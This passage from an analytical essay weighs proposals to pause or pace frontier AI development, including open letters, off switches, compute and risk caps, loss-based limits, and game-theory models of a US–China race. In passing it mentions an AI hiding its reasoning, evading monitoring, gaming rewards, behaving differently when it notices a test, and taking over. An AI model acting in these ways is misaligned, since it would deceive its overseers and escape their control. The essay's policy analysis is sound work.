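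The incidents of 2026 were closer to near misses than to disasters. Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, found that people who knew about a near miss made riskier choices than people who did not, apparently because they took the lucky escape as a sign of safety. If governments and companies react the same way, incidents that do little harm may be poor warnings.

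### Will the decisive evidence come too late?

Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, thinks people should not count on getting clear evidence in time. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, an essay for TIME, Irving (2026) puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50%. He says the figure is imprecise and reflects several basic disagreements about AI. He expects these to stay unresolved until it is too late to change course, and he wants to pause development now.

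Irving argues that a superintelligent AI would need only four kinds of skill to kill everyone: hacking, persuasion, hiding its thoughts from people, and planning and coordination between agents (*Media Monitor*, 2026). He thinks these are very close to the skills that companies already train for. If so, there may be no separate, obviously dangerous ability whose appearance could serve as a warning.

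Irving's other reason is that all the evidence so far comes from models that are still weaker than people in important respects. In the interview *Geoffrey Irving on how to solve alignment*, he says the companies' safety plans might work, but there is no compelling evidence that they will still work once systems go from human-level to superhuman. He thinks this change could be complete within two to three years, though Reed's summary of the interview says he accepts it could take 10 to 20.

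In the worked example, Irving's view means that w is close to zero. The expected loss from waiting for a warning would then be almost 10, compared with 6 from acting now. At his 50% estimate of the danger, acting would be worthwhile even if the action itself caused a loss of nearly 40. But someone who puts the danger at 1% should accept a loss of no more than 0.8 for the same protection, and if Irving is right that the disagreements will last, no evidence will settle in time whose estimate is better. His argument is a strong reason not to wait for agreement but a weaker reason to pause immediately, because a sceptic can accept that proof will come too late and still think the danger is too small to justify a pause.

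Evidence can also change people's minds without settling the question. In August, Irving argued, partly because of the recent incidents, that nobody at a leading AI company should be working on making models more capable. Mowshowitz, who quotes him, disagreed but wrote that he was much less sure than two weeks earlier. Companies may be harder to persuade. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026), Irving observes that they tend not to act on ambiguous evidence. He was discussing evidence about whether rivals would join a pause, but evidence about the danger is often just as ambiguous.

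### What early alarms cost

Bostrom worries that a premature pause would make people refuse a later one. The same worry applies to warnings that nobody acts on. If people call for a pause that never happens and no catastrophe follows, they may lose credibility, and others may take later calls for safety work less seriously. Carlsmith also worries that badly judged restraint could cause a backlash without making anyone safer.

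This loss of credibility would often be undeserved. Someone who correctly warns of three separate dangers, each 10% likely, has a 73% chance of seeing none of them happen. But losing credibility could still do harm. In the worked example, if w is 80% and f is 20%, the expected loss is 4.64 from waiting for a warning and 6 from acting now. That assumes people respond to every warning. If they ignored more than about a quarter of them, acting now would be better.

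Bostrom's concern is a reason to save the most disruptive measures for stronger evidence, but it also makes relying on a later warning riskier. If people are likely to be tired of alarms by the time a decisive one comes, it may be better to act while they still pay attention to them.

One reply is that people get better at responding to danger with practice. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee whom Mowshowitz quotes, wants slower development partly so that independent auditors can "get lots of reps in" overseeing AI companies. People also get better at investigating incidents by doing it. In its July review, Anthropic found real problems that nobody there had noticed, and its staff now have some practice at looking for them.

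This reply works best for small measures. An audit that finds nothing wrong still trains the auditors, and few people would call it a false alarm, but a year-long halt that turned up no danger would be much harder to defend. Nobody seems to have measured whether the practice gained from small interventions outweighs the credibility lost when they turn out to be unnecessary.

### Speed limits that change with the evidence

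Going ahead slowly is another option besides acting and waiting. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, study how a regulator should control a company when both are still learning whether a technology is dangerous. People can learn by using the technology on a larger scale or by waiting for its effects to become visible. In the model, a company can expand the technology but can never scale it back.

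In a simple version with illustrative numbers, a company can run a technology at small or full scale for two periods. There is a 60% chance that it is good, in which case it brings benefits of 10 per period at small scale and 20 at full scale. Otherwise it does the same amount of harm.

| Plan | Value to society if people learn only by using it | Value to society if time alone reveals the truth |
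|---|---|---|
| Full scale from the start | 8 | 8 |
| Start small, expand only after good news | 10 | 10 |
| Start in the second period | 4 | 12 |

If people can learn how dangerous the technology is only by using it, starting small is best, and a complete halt would be worse than going ahead at full speed. A halt is best if they can learn this just by waiting.

Now suppose the company suffers only half of the harm. It would value full scale from the start at 16 and a small start at 14, so it would expand too fast. If people learn only by doing, a regulator can solve this by capping the first period at small scale and raising the cap only after good news. Koh and Sanguanmoo call this an adaptive speed limit. The regulator works out how fast it would expand the technology if the decision were its own, given what it knows, and makes that the company's maximum speed.

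Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that such a limit gives the best guaranteed result when the regulator doesn't know what the company has learned or exactly how far its interests differ from society's. The regulator doesn't need to penalize the company for going slowly, because a company in this model is always at least as willing to take risks as society. If it holds back, it probably has information that makes caution sensible for everyone. They also show that, under certain conditions, no other policy offers the same guarantee and is one the regulator would still want to follow later. This matters for AI because a company that expects the government to give in has little reason to slow down.

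The same result holds if time also allows people to develop protections, such as better safety methods. But the model assumes one company and a regulator that can enforce the limit, so it doesn't cover rivals in other countries. Koh and Sanguanmoo also don't calculate how fast AI should advance. To do that, a regulator would need to know how much people learn at each level of capability. If Irving is right that the behaviour of weaker models is weak evidence of how superhuman ones will behave, good results at one level would be a poor reason to raise the limit to the next.

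## What has to be ready beforehand for a later pause to be possible?

A late pause or speed limit is useful only if somebody can impose it. Many people therefore want to act now to build the means of slowing AI down, and decide later whether to use them. The idea appeals to people who disagree about how dangerous AI is, including many AI developers.

### A letter and an off switch

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support international work on technical and political ways to control the speed of automated AI development, in which AI does much of the research that produces better AI. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reports 1,134 signatories on the first day, from companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta.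 Almost a quarter of them were anonymous, according to akrolsmir's saved copy of the list, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Willison (2026) gives a later total of 1,324. The signatories include Dario Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Ilya Sutskever of Safe Superintelligence.

The signatories wanted the tools to slow down if that ever becomes necessary, but did not ask for an immediate pause, as Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. In its statement of support, which Mowshowitz quotes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, OpenAI places the need "at some point in the future". Someone who expects never to need a slowdown can sign such a letter alongside someone who wants one next month. That probably helped attract signatures, but it leaves open what would justify a slowdown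 and who would decide.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has a more definite plan, which it calls an "off switch". Governments would build the technical, legal and institutional means to shut down dangerous AI projects anywhere and to check that nobody was continuing in secret. They would monitor advanced chips, restrict the publication of more efficient algorithms and steer key researchers towards safer work. MIRI's *Summary: AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* argues that countries could start on this before they agree on a halt, because it seems uncontroversial that humanity should be able to stop a potentially catastrophic technology. They might later use the switch in response to a disaster, or decide to use it before one happens.

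MIRI fully expects to want the off switch used, because it considers a global halt the only sufficient response to AI. It recommends the switch in case a halt is not yet politically feasible. It is also possible to start preparing too late. MIRI warns that monitoring chips is promising mainly because the supply chain is so fragile at present, and would become much less promising if the supply chain expanded.

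In *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, written for the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) assess the letter. They find some empirical support for its premise that companies are close to fully automating AI research. The claims that this would be dangerous and that an option to pace is a good response rest more on qualitative arguments. They also find the word "pacing" vague and propose a conditional version, in which the government would specify in advance which kinds of automated research are likely to pose severe risks. A company that crossed one of these thresholds would have a reason to move computing power and staff to serving customers, building applications or making AI safer.

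Someone who doubts that AI research will ever accelerate dangerously can accept such a rule, because if they are right it will never apply. Fist and colleagues list 23 preparations that they think are worthwhile even if the danger turns out to be small. These include at least $84 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests AI for the US government, and a data centre whose activity outsiders can fully verify. They also think that a government caught unprepared by a serious incident might respond much more crudely, such as by banning new data centres.

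### Four ways to slow down

The AI Futures Project published its proposals about a week after the letter. It thinks the US government could make American companies slow down with essentially no further preparation, although preparation would make this cheaper and more effective. The four options it proposes differ in what auditors would have to see and how a company could cheat.

The simplest pause would halt all improvement of the most capable models, including unreleased ones. The government could require companies to spend all their computing power on serving customers. Auditors would then only have to check that the customers and their requests were real. But a company could rush to generate training data before the halt began, and its staff could keep finding ways to run models more efficiently. The company could also pay an outside firm to generate training data with the company's models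 and send it back. The group would therefore forbid companies from buying AI-generated data or training on their customers' data.

A milder rule would require companies to use, for example, 70% of their computing power to serve customers and 25% for safety research, leaving 5% for making AI more capable. Auditors would need access like a privileged employee's to check how the computing power was used. Companies could cheat by labeling capability research as safety research, since the two are often hard to tell apart. The group would therefore make companies publish the code and results of their safety work, with limited exceptions, so that a company that cheated would be paying for research its competitors got for free. But companies might keep their best methods out of published research, which would make the safety work less relevant to their real systems. The group suggests starting with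 a 5% safety share while auditors work out the details.

A rule could also limit companies to older models for AI research, for instance those that finished training at least nine months earlier. If the time horizons of the best models double every four months, a nine-month-old model has about a fifth of the current best horizon. If they double every seven months, it has about two-fifths, so the rule slows research more when progress is fast. The public would also probably get each model before the company could use it to build the next one. Auditors would have to look at what models were doing and decide whether it counted as AI research. Exceptions for testing and safety research would be useful, but a company could use them to hide other work.

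The AI Futures Project prefers a cap on risk itself, if a government can run it well. Independent assessors with employee-level access would estimate how likely each company was to cause a catastrophe in the coming period, and the company would have to keep that risk below a limit. Unlike a limit on computing power, this would reward a company for withdrawing a misbehaving model or choosing a safer but less efficient design. But companies would press the assessors to call their models safe, and it is hard to build an institution that can resist such pressure. Assessors would also need to produce numerical risk estimates that nobody produces now. METR's risk report, which the AI Futures Project cites as a precedent, contains no quantitative estimates.

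Much more has to be ready for an agreement between countries. A government might get around checks that would be good enough for a company, for example by tampering with hardware. The group recommends work on devices that monitor the traffic between chips, and on ways to modify data centres so that they can run AI models but not train them. It also wants early measures to limit "dark compute", meaning chips that nobody monitors. Without this preparation, each country might have to switch off most of its AI chips to convince the others that it had stopped.

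### One per cent a month

The AI Futures Project illustrates how a risk cap might work using its earlier guess that full-speed development would carry a 75% chance of irreversible AI takeover, which good regulation could cut to about 40%. It says that, with three leading companies, this means an average risk of roughly 1% a month for each.

The figure fits a period of 18 months, the group's estimate for full-speed development. If three companies each run a 1% risk every month for 18 months, the chance that none of them causes a takeover is 0.99⁵⁴, or 58%, so the total risk is 42%. At full speed, each company's monthly risk would be about 2.5%.

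But pacing is supposed to make development take longer. If it took 30 months, a risk of 1% a month per company would add up to 60%, and each company would have to stay below about 0.6% a month to keep the total at 40%. A monthly cap therefore has to become stricter as the slowdown gets longer, or the government should cap the total risk instead.

The proposed limit for AI of 1% a month still allows an enormous risk. The group notes that American aviation rules allow at most a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. The AI limit is about 14,000 times as high per hour, and the failure would be far worse than a plane crash. The group still thinks companies might find this limit extremely difficult to meet.

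### What should a limit measure?

Sam Altman has described to OpenAI's staff three pacing proposals that the industry had discussed. The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* predicted that the company would soon discover how hard pacing is, and that getting every developer to agree on a method would be harder still. Much of the difficulty is in deciding how to measure what AI can do.

California and New York identify the most advanced models by the computing power used to train them, with a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. That threshold is already out of date. According to a Chinese account, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Anthropic disclosed in December that most of the models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, had used less than that. Better algorithms had made up the difference. Anthropic has asked since June for a threshold of 10²⁵, but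 better algorithms could make that outdated too.

OpenAI has proposed using pretraining loss to help set limits on AI development. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token, or short piece of text, in a vast body of writing and code. Loss measures how badly it predicts, so lower is better. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that most of a modern model's intelligence comes from this process. A limit on loss might therefore catch dangerous abilities that nobody has thought to test for. He wants developers to agree on "common limits", based on loss and other measurements, and not to cross them until they can understand and monitor AI well enough.

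Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" when OpenAI's loss falls to between 0.68 and 0.70. The company's best unreleased model reached 0.732 in November. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that OpenAI's loss has fallen by about 0.156 a year since February, seven times as fast as before. At that rate it would reach 0.70 in about two and a half months, compared with nearly a year and a half at the old rate. The acceleration might be partly an artefact, a concern Toby Ord has raised, and OpenAI admits that it measured loss on only a small amount of text (Mowshowitz 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). If the acceleration is real, there is very little time to negotiate a limit.

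A common limit also has to be measured on the same scale for every lab. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic splits each word into more tokens than OpenAI does, which lowers its loss per token. Suppose two models predict a word equally well, with a total loss of 1.2. If one splits the word into two tokens and the other into three, their losses per token are 0.6 and 0.4. An auditor could make the losses comparable by measuring loss per character on the same text.

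Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, raises deeper objections in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. One is that it misses what models learn afterwards through reinforcement learning, in which developers reward them for solving problems and behaving well. Figures from his post for four older OpenAI models, reported by 机器之心, show how much this matters.

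| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model.

Kaplan also thinks that companies could easily make their models' loss look worse without weakening the final product, for example by changing how they finish pretraining. Customers pay for what a model can do and don't care about its loss. But to get a lower score on a broad test of ability, a company would have to sell a worse model or lie to auditors.

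Kaplan's remaining objection is that a cap on pretraining would push companies towards heavier reinforcement learning on smaller models, which may be more dangerous. Anthropic trains its models on thousands of reinforcement learning tasks, and a badly designed reward in any of them can teach a model to chase scores. In automated audits of four recent Claude models, the score for misaligned behaviour fell steadily from 3.19 to 2.67 as the pretrained model got stronger. Four models are not much evidence, and the one that behaved best was also the most likely to notice that it was being tested. Kaplan concedes that stronger pretraining is also risky, because it lets models do more without writing down reasoning that people can check.

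Only the last objection suggests that a limit on loss could do harm, since the other two show that companies could get around it. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, agree that companies could game the measure. They add that reinforcement learning alone may already be enough to turn existing pretrained models into a superhuman AI researcher. They would still welcome the limit if a reasonable third party enforced it, because it would slow development somewhat and set a standard that people could improve.

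Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and combine it with tests of the finished model, tests of whether it can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI speeds up AI research. Auditors would apply these to unreleased models too. That seems essential, because anyone who tested only released models would have missed a recent increase in capability. In November, Anthropic's best unreleased model scored 186.3 on the company's capability index, compared with 179.4 for its best released model.

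### Will companies keep their promises?

Amodei wants legislation to back up voluntary restraint. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay from the autumn of 2026, he proposed that companies admit embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with access like an employee's. He also proposed that democratic governments and industry manage the pace of AI together, and that the United States seek coordination with China on safety while keeping its export controls.

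In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) outlines a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to stop AI from improving itself without human control, and pacing of the most advanced models. He would let American states pass stricter laws, and would not exempt companies from liability for harm just because they followed the rules. He still considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes that people can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

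*On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) supports Amodei on state laws and liability but says Amodei asserts without argument that careful work can make AI safe. If careful work cannot make AI safe, Anthropic's promise to stop matters a great deal.

Anthropic has abandoned a similar promise before. Its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy committed it to pausing the training of more capable models if its safety measures fell behind. In February 2026 it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, arguing that stopping while less careful rivals carried on could make the world less safe. About five months later, it had models that METR thought might already have crossed its early-warning threshold for automated research. Whether or not Anthropic was right about its rivals, the promise was gone by the time it might have been needed.

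AI companies do sometimes pause or delay training. Altman said that the attack on Hugging Face forced OpenAI to pause its training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay pretraining its next leading model by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment. At the recent pace of doubling every four months, time horizons grow by about a quarter in six weeks. These examples show that a company can stop at short notice without special arrangements, but not that it would accept a pause long enough to fall behind its competitors. Somebody outside the company would need the power to enforce a promise to pause that long, and probably to bind its competitors too.

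### How a pause could go wrong

Bostrom warns that a poorly implemented pause could do more harm than good. Some of the failures he fears come from bad timing, some from progress that continues during the pause, and some from dangers that have nothing to do with AI.

| Cause | What could go wrong | What preparation could do |
|---|---|---|
| Bad timing | The pause starts too early, and people refuse a later one | Make this less likely, if people agree on thresholds in advance |
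| Bad timing | A temporary pause becomes a permanent ban | Set conditions for resuming, though a later government could change them |
| Continuing progress | AI improves suddenly when the pause ends | Largely prevent this, if limits on development stay in force |
| Continuing progress | People become able to run dangerous models on consumer hardware | Delay this by controlling chips and the spread of algorithms |
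| Other dangers | People die of disease, war or pandemics while they wait | Very little, except by making the pause shorter |

Preparation helps most against a sudden jump, because governments can decide beforehand what companies may do with their unused computing power. Stopping researchers from discovering better algorithms is harder. Larsen and colleagues warn that under a limit on loss alone, companies would have strong reason to keep looking for such algorithms, and rivals could steal what they found. So Larsen and colleagues propose limiting research on pretraining algorithms as well as the largest training runs.

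Agreed thresholds would help governments time a pause only if the measurements are good. A threshold based on computing power would now miss some of the most capable models, so a government that relied on it might act too late. Officials need a way to revise the measure quickly, but this would also let them weaken it under pressure from companies.

Badly designed rules are also a danger. Fist and colleagues want to avoid measures that put more cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage. The AI Futures Project worries that a weak risk assessment system could crowd out simpler rules that are harder to game. Pilots would help, because people could discover loopholes while little depended on the rules. The AI Futures Project recommends starting now by reserving 5% to 20% of computing power for safety.

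### Could a ready-made brake do harm?

Governments that have the means to stop AI development may use them too readily. After a minor incident, officials under pressure could order a halt within days that would otherwise have taken months to work out. A government that can inspect every large data centre and shut down any project could also use that power to punish a company it dislikes or protect one it favours. Fist and colleagues therefore advise against any new regulatory apparatus that is likely to be misused, for instance by concentrating power in a few companies.

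MIRI thinks an off switch built through international cooperation would carry a relatively low risk of authoritarian control. It sees more danger in a halt that comes after one country has gained a decisive lead in AI. The comparison is plausible, but cooperation between governments would not necessarily protect people from their own government.

A rough calculation shows how much the type of misuse matters. In the earlier example, there was a 10% chance of a danger that would cause a loss of 100, and acting would prevent 80% of that loss but cause a loss of 4 itself. If preparation raises the chance of acting in time from 30% to 70%, its average benefit is about 3 (0.1 × 0.4 × 76). If the only drawback were a needless pause, with a loss of 4, preparation would have to make one about 76 percentage points more likely to cancel that benefit. But if the same powers could help to entrench an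 oppressive government, with a loss of 40, making that about 8 points more likely would be enough.

Premature use is therefore a fairly weak objection to preparing, but lasting abuse of power is a serious one. The AI Futures Project thinks some of its options are easier to abuse than others. A rule reserving a minimum share of computing power for customers applies equally to every leading company, and violations are relatively easy to notice. A cap on risk depends on assessors' judgment, and a company they treated unfairly would have no way to prove it. The group still regards a well-run risk cap as the best system. A country that does not trust its future governments might reasonably prefer the cruder rule, even though it would provide less safety for the same delay.

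## Should one company or country stop before the others do?

A company or government that has everything ready for a pause may still refuse to stop while its rivals carry on. How long a pause can last depends on who takes part, and Bostrom distinguishes three cases.

The leading developer could pause on its own and use its lead to work on safety, which people call "burning the lead." The pause can last only until the nearest rival catches up, perhaps a few months. The developer then has to launch or fall behind, so the pause is unlikely to become a permanent ban.

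A government could impose a moratorium on every company in its country. The companies would no longer have to worry about domestic competitors overtaking them, so the pause could last as long as the country's lead over foreign rivals. The AI Futures Project estimates that lead at roughly a year for the United States. Officials would have to decide when to end the moratorium, and they might give in to companies too early or keep extending it.

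An international prohibition could last for decades, since no country that obeyed it would be catching up. It would end when its members agreed that it was safe to continue development, when one of them withdrew or cheated, or when better algorithms let unmonitored projects build dangerous AI. It could also become permanent more easily than a pause by one company or country, because no competitor would force anyone to end it.

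### Keeping a lead in order to spend it

In the autumn of 2026, Alexander (2026) started a dispute with *Against SURA*, which attacked the idea that companies worried about AI should stop at once, whatever their rivals do. He calls this idea SURA, short for "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness". As he describes it, SURA also requires employees to quit, even if they work on safety, and worried countries to restrict AI, even if others race on.

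Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, would prefer a decades-long global pause, which he calls Plan A. His fallback is Plan C, in which the safety-minded companies keep developing AI and try to stay ahead. Just before reaching superintelligence, they pause together for as long as their joint lead allows and use their nearly superintelligent systems for alignment research. They release the result at the last moment before a less careful company overtakes them. This is Bostrom's "swift to harbor, slow to berth", except that a rival's progress determines when the pause ends.

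A company that stops today gives up this option. In *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Mowshowitz (2026) rejects much of Alexander's essay. But he agrees with what he considers its best argument, that a global pause will probably not happen and so a large share of humanity's chances may depend on Plan C. He still thinks reasonable versions of SURA would probably help both plans, and that employees who resign while raising the alarm obviously have an effect. Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic supports the point about employees.

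Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, gives an economic reason to keep a lead. Monitoring and delays are expensive, and a company can afford them only if it is ahead and has some market power. If the leaders stopped, the companies behind would catch up, and Decker expects all of them would then take more risks. The AI start-up Mechanize sponsored his post, though he says his views are independent. A lead does help a company afford caution, but the company can also use it to go faster.

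In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objects that every side could reason the same way. He borrows a distinction from Alexander's earlier essays between logical debate, which favours whoever is right, and violence, which works equally well for good and bad people. Buterin thinks Plan C is like violence in this respect, since a company or country only has to believe it is the responsible one to justify racing.

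Alexander replies that his first choice is a mutual pause that includes governments, and his second is a pause among the most safety-minded companies (quoted in Pace, 2026, *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*). He accepts that the companies might fail to agree on one. This only partly answers Buterin. A company following Plan C behaves much like a reckless one until the last few months, so its rivals, who cannot tell that it means to stop, have good reason to speed up.

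Plan C also requires a lead large enough to be worth using up. *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026) argues that Anthropic is roughly following this plan and, as things stand, will end up with a lead of less than a month. If that is right, Anthropic would give up very little by stopping now, at least in terms of its own safety research.

### A pause that ends if nobody follows

Irving replied to Alexander within days, arguing that a unilateral pause could take a better form. A leading company would announce that it had stopped its largest training runs, and perhaps its smaller capability experiments. It would define the pause to suit its own teams, which is much easier than agreeing on a definition with competitors, and offer to adapt the definition as others joined. Its researchers would move to alignment and product work. If others did not follow, the company would resume training.

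This answers Alexander's complaint that SURA includes no plan for what happens if the race continues. Irving also disputes Alexander's view that companies would more readily agree to a conditional pause than to an outright one. To keep a conditional promise, a company would have to act on ambiguous evidence about its rivals, which Irving thinks companies seldom do. Irving's own plan has a similar weakness, because somebody has to decide whether others have followed, and a company that is losing customers may conclude too quickly that they have not.

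We can estimate how much a failed attempt to start a wider pause would increase the risk. Suppose a company has a six-month lead, launching superintelligence carries a 50% risk, and safety work during a pause halves that risk each year. If the company uses its whole lead to pause just before launch, the risk falls to 35.4%. If it first pauses for a month and nobody follows, it has only five months left and launches at a risk of 37.5%, assuming it learned nothing useful in that month. If others do follow and everyone pauses for two years, the risk falls to 12.5%. The attempt is therefore worthwhile if it has more than about an 8% chance of success.

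If risk fell by 94% a year, as in Gan's example, a month of lead would be worth more, so the attempt would need a 21% chance of success. Nobody knows the real chance. Several chief executives had already called for a slowdown by then, so an 8% chance does not seem far-fetched, but none of them had stopped for long.

A partial stop may achieve very little. Anthropic delayed pretraining its next leading model by six weeks but continued its other research. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that this postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, or slightly more. He expects a longer delay from another Anthropic experiment, in which the company waits two weeks before using each new model to help build the next. He estimates that if developers did this throughout the transition, it would delay AI that can do nearly all white-collar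 work by about four weeks.

### How many years does safety need?

The table shows how much a pause of each length would reduce a launch risk of 50%.

| Length of pause | Risk falls 94% a year | Risk falls 50% a year | Risk falls 10% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 40% | 47% | 50% |
| 6 months | 12% | 35% | 47% |
| 2 years | 0.2% | 12.5% | 40.5% |
| 10 years | almost 0 | 0.05% | 17% |

Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because of authoritarian rivals, but he wants to slow down. Iyer (2026), in *Pacing will look great in most worlds*, quotes him as seeing a strong chance of gaining "at least an extra year or two" for safety work. For this, the United States and China would each slow themselves down, and the United States would also block theft and shipments of materials to China.

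Lifland, who works at the AI Futures Project, infers that Amodei thinks a slowdown within America could make the risk very small, although Amodei never quite says so. Lifland believes the slowdown would have to last many years to do that, far longer than America's lead over China. He doubts that researchers are only a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence, even with AI's help.

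Reducing the risk from 50% to 1% would take 1.4 years if it fell by 94% a year, 5.6 years if it fell by 50%, and 37 years if it fell by 10%. Someone could therefore agree with Amodei about China and the length of America's lead but still reject his plan because they expect safety research to be slower. The 94% rate is hard to reconcile with Lifland's "many years", even though Gan derived it from the AI Futures Project's own guesses about risk.

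### Pause, negotiate, and resume if talks fail

Lifland's plan for the United States resembles Irving's plan for a company. The government would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to buy time and to show China that it was serious. It would then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. American companies would resume only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race. Even then, they would go as slowly as they could without losing, while the government tried to slow China down.

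The main difficulty is that talks take time. The first American–Soviet negotiations on limiting strategic weapons lasted two and a half years, from 1969 to 1972. If the United States paused and China kept developing AI at full speed, a one-year American lead would run out long before such talks ended. A pause of a few months might be enough to show whether China was willing to slow down too. But if it was not, the United States would have less of its lead left for a later pause, which might be more useful.

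The AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2040: Plan A* describes a successful agreement in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence until 2040, when it would otherwise have arrived in 2030. The group recommends this course but does not predict it. In the scenario, computing power keeps growing, while governments hold back better algorithms and require AI research to be public.

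A reader objected that somebody might still discover a method for producing superintelligence on modest hardware. This reader proposed making it a serious crime to spread advanced AI knowledge, and stationing American and Chinese experts in each other's laboratories. Another reader replied that both governments would then know any such method, and either could use it in secret. One of the scenario's authors added that restricting speech would make it harder for the public to judge the dangers. Neither openness nor secrecy seems to solve the problem, so a ten-year agreement probably depends on nobody finding such a method.

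Some people want much longer than ten years. Plan S, an alternative that the AI Futures Project also takes seriously, would aim for more than 25. One commenter who had worked on the project guessed that strict limits on the supply of computing power could often provide 15 to 30 years without any attempt to stop algorithmic progress.

### When is a moratorium in a country's own interest?

Critics of a moratorium often argue that each country does better by racing, whatever the other does. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) shows that whether this is true depends on how bad a catastrophe would be. Two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence.

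In their model, two countries each choose to race or to pause. If the winner keeps control of its AI, it gets 1 and the loser gets 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. If the winner loses control, both countries get −C. A winner that paused never loses control, but a winner that raced does so 15% of the time, a figure loosely based on surveys of AI researchers. Racing also makes a country more likely to win, by an amount that depends on σ, the uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence.

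Suppose the two countries are level, W is 1 and σ is 0.1. If they make the same choice, each wins half the time. If only one races, its chance of winning is 1/(1 + e^(−0.15/σ)), or 82%. If C is 4, its average payoff is then 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15 × 4), or about 0.20. The table gives country A's average payoff in each case, followed by country B's.

| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 0.50, 0.50 | −0.31, 0.20 |
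| A races | 0.20, −0.31 | −0.18, −0.18 |

Each country does best by copying the other, so a mutual pause and a mutual race are both stable. Country A should pause if it thinks Country B is at least 31% likely to pause too.

The result changes with C. Let R be the rival's chance of winning when both countries make the same choice, and let B = 0.15/σ. Pausing is then the better reply to a rival that pauses if:

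C ≥ (W/0.15) × (1 − e^(−B)) × R − 1

It is the better reply to a rival that races if:

C ≥ (0.85W/0.15) × (e^B − 1) × R − 1

In the example, these thresholds are about 1.6 and 8.9. If C is below 1.6, both countries race, even though they might both prefer a mutual pause. If C is above 8.9, each should pause whatever the other does. Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that mutual restraint is the rational choice for both America and China. In this model, that is true if C is above 1.6, but between 1.6 and 8.9 the two countries also have to trust each other.

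A smaller prize makes a moratorium easier. If W is 0.7, the thresholds fall to 0.8 and 5.9. More uncertainty about how to build superintelligence also helps, because cutting corners is then less likely to decide the race. If σ is 0.2, the thresholds fall to 0.8 and 2.2.

A large lead gives the leader more reason to pause and the follower more reason to race. Suppose the leader would win 88% of the time if both countries made the same choice. The leader should then pause if C is above 1.4, even if the follower races, but the follower should race unless C is above 3.6, even if the leader pauses. If C is between 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses and the follower races, which raises the follower's chance of winning from 12% to 38%. Many opponents of an American pause fear this outcome.

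The model is too favourable to stopping alone, because a country that pauses in it is still developing AI carefully and has an 18% chance of beating an equal rival that races. If a country that stopped had no chance of winning, racing would be the better reply to a racing rival however large C was. The risk of catastrophe would be 15% whether one country raced or both did, so stopping alone would only give up the chance of winning. A mutual pause would still be stable if C was above 2.3. But with C at 4, each country would have to think the other at least 63% likely to pause, instead of 31%, for pausing to be the better choice.

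Stopping alone could still make sense if it persuaded the other country to stop, or if one country racing alone would take fewer risks than two racing each other. The model cannot represent either possibility because it has only one round and a fixed level of risk.

The model also assumes that pausing makes superintelligence perfectly safe, however long that takes. If pausing reduced the risk only from 15% to 5%, with the same chances of winning, the thresholds in the main example would rise from 1.6 and 8.9 to 2.7 and 13.8. A government that expects safety research to be slow therefore has less reason to accept a short moratorium, even if it considers a catastrophe just as bad.

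Roussel and colleagues think governments increasingly see the danger as serious, citing open letters by experts, opinion polls, and the safety institutes that several countries have founded since 2023. This evidence shows that concern has grown, but not that any government's estimate of C has passed the threshold. Roussel and colleagues themselves say there currently appears to be little room for a moratorium.

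### Would a pause end the investment boom?

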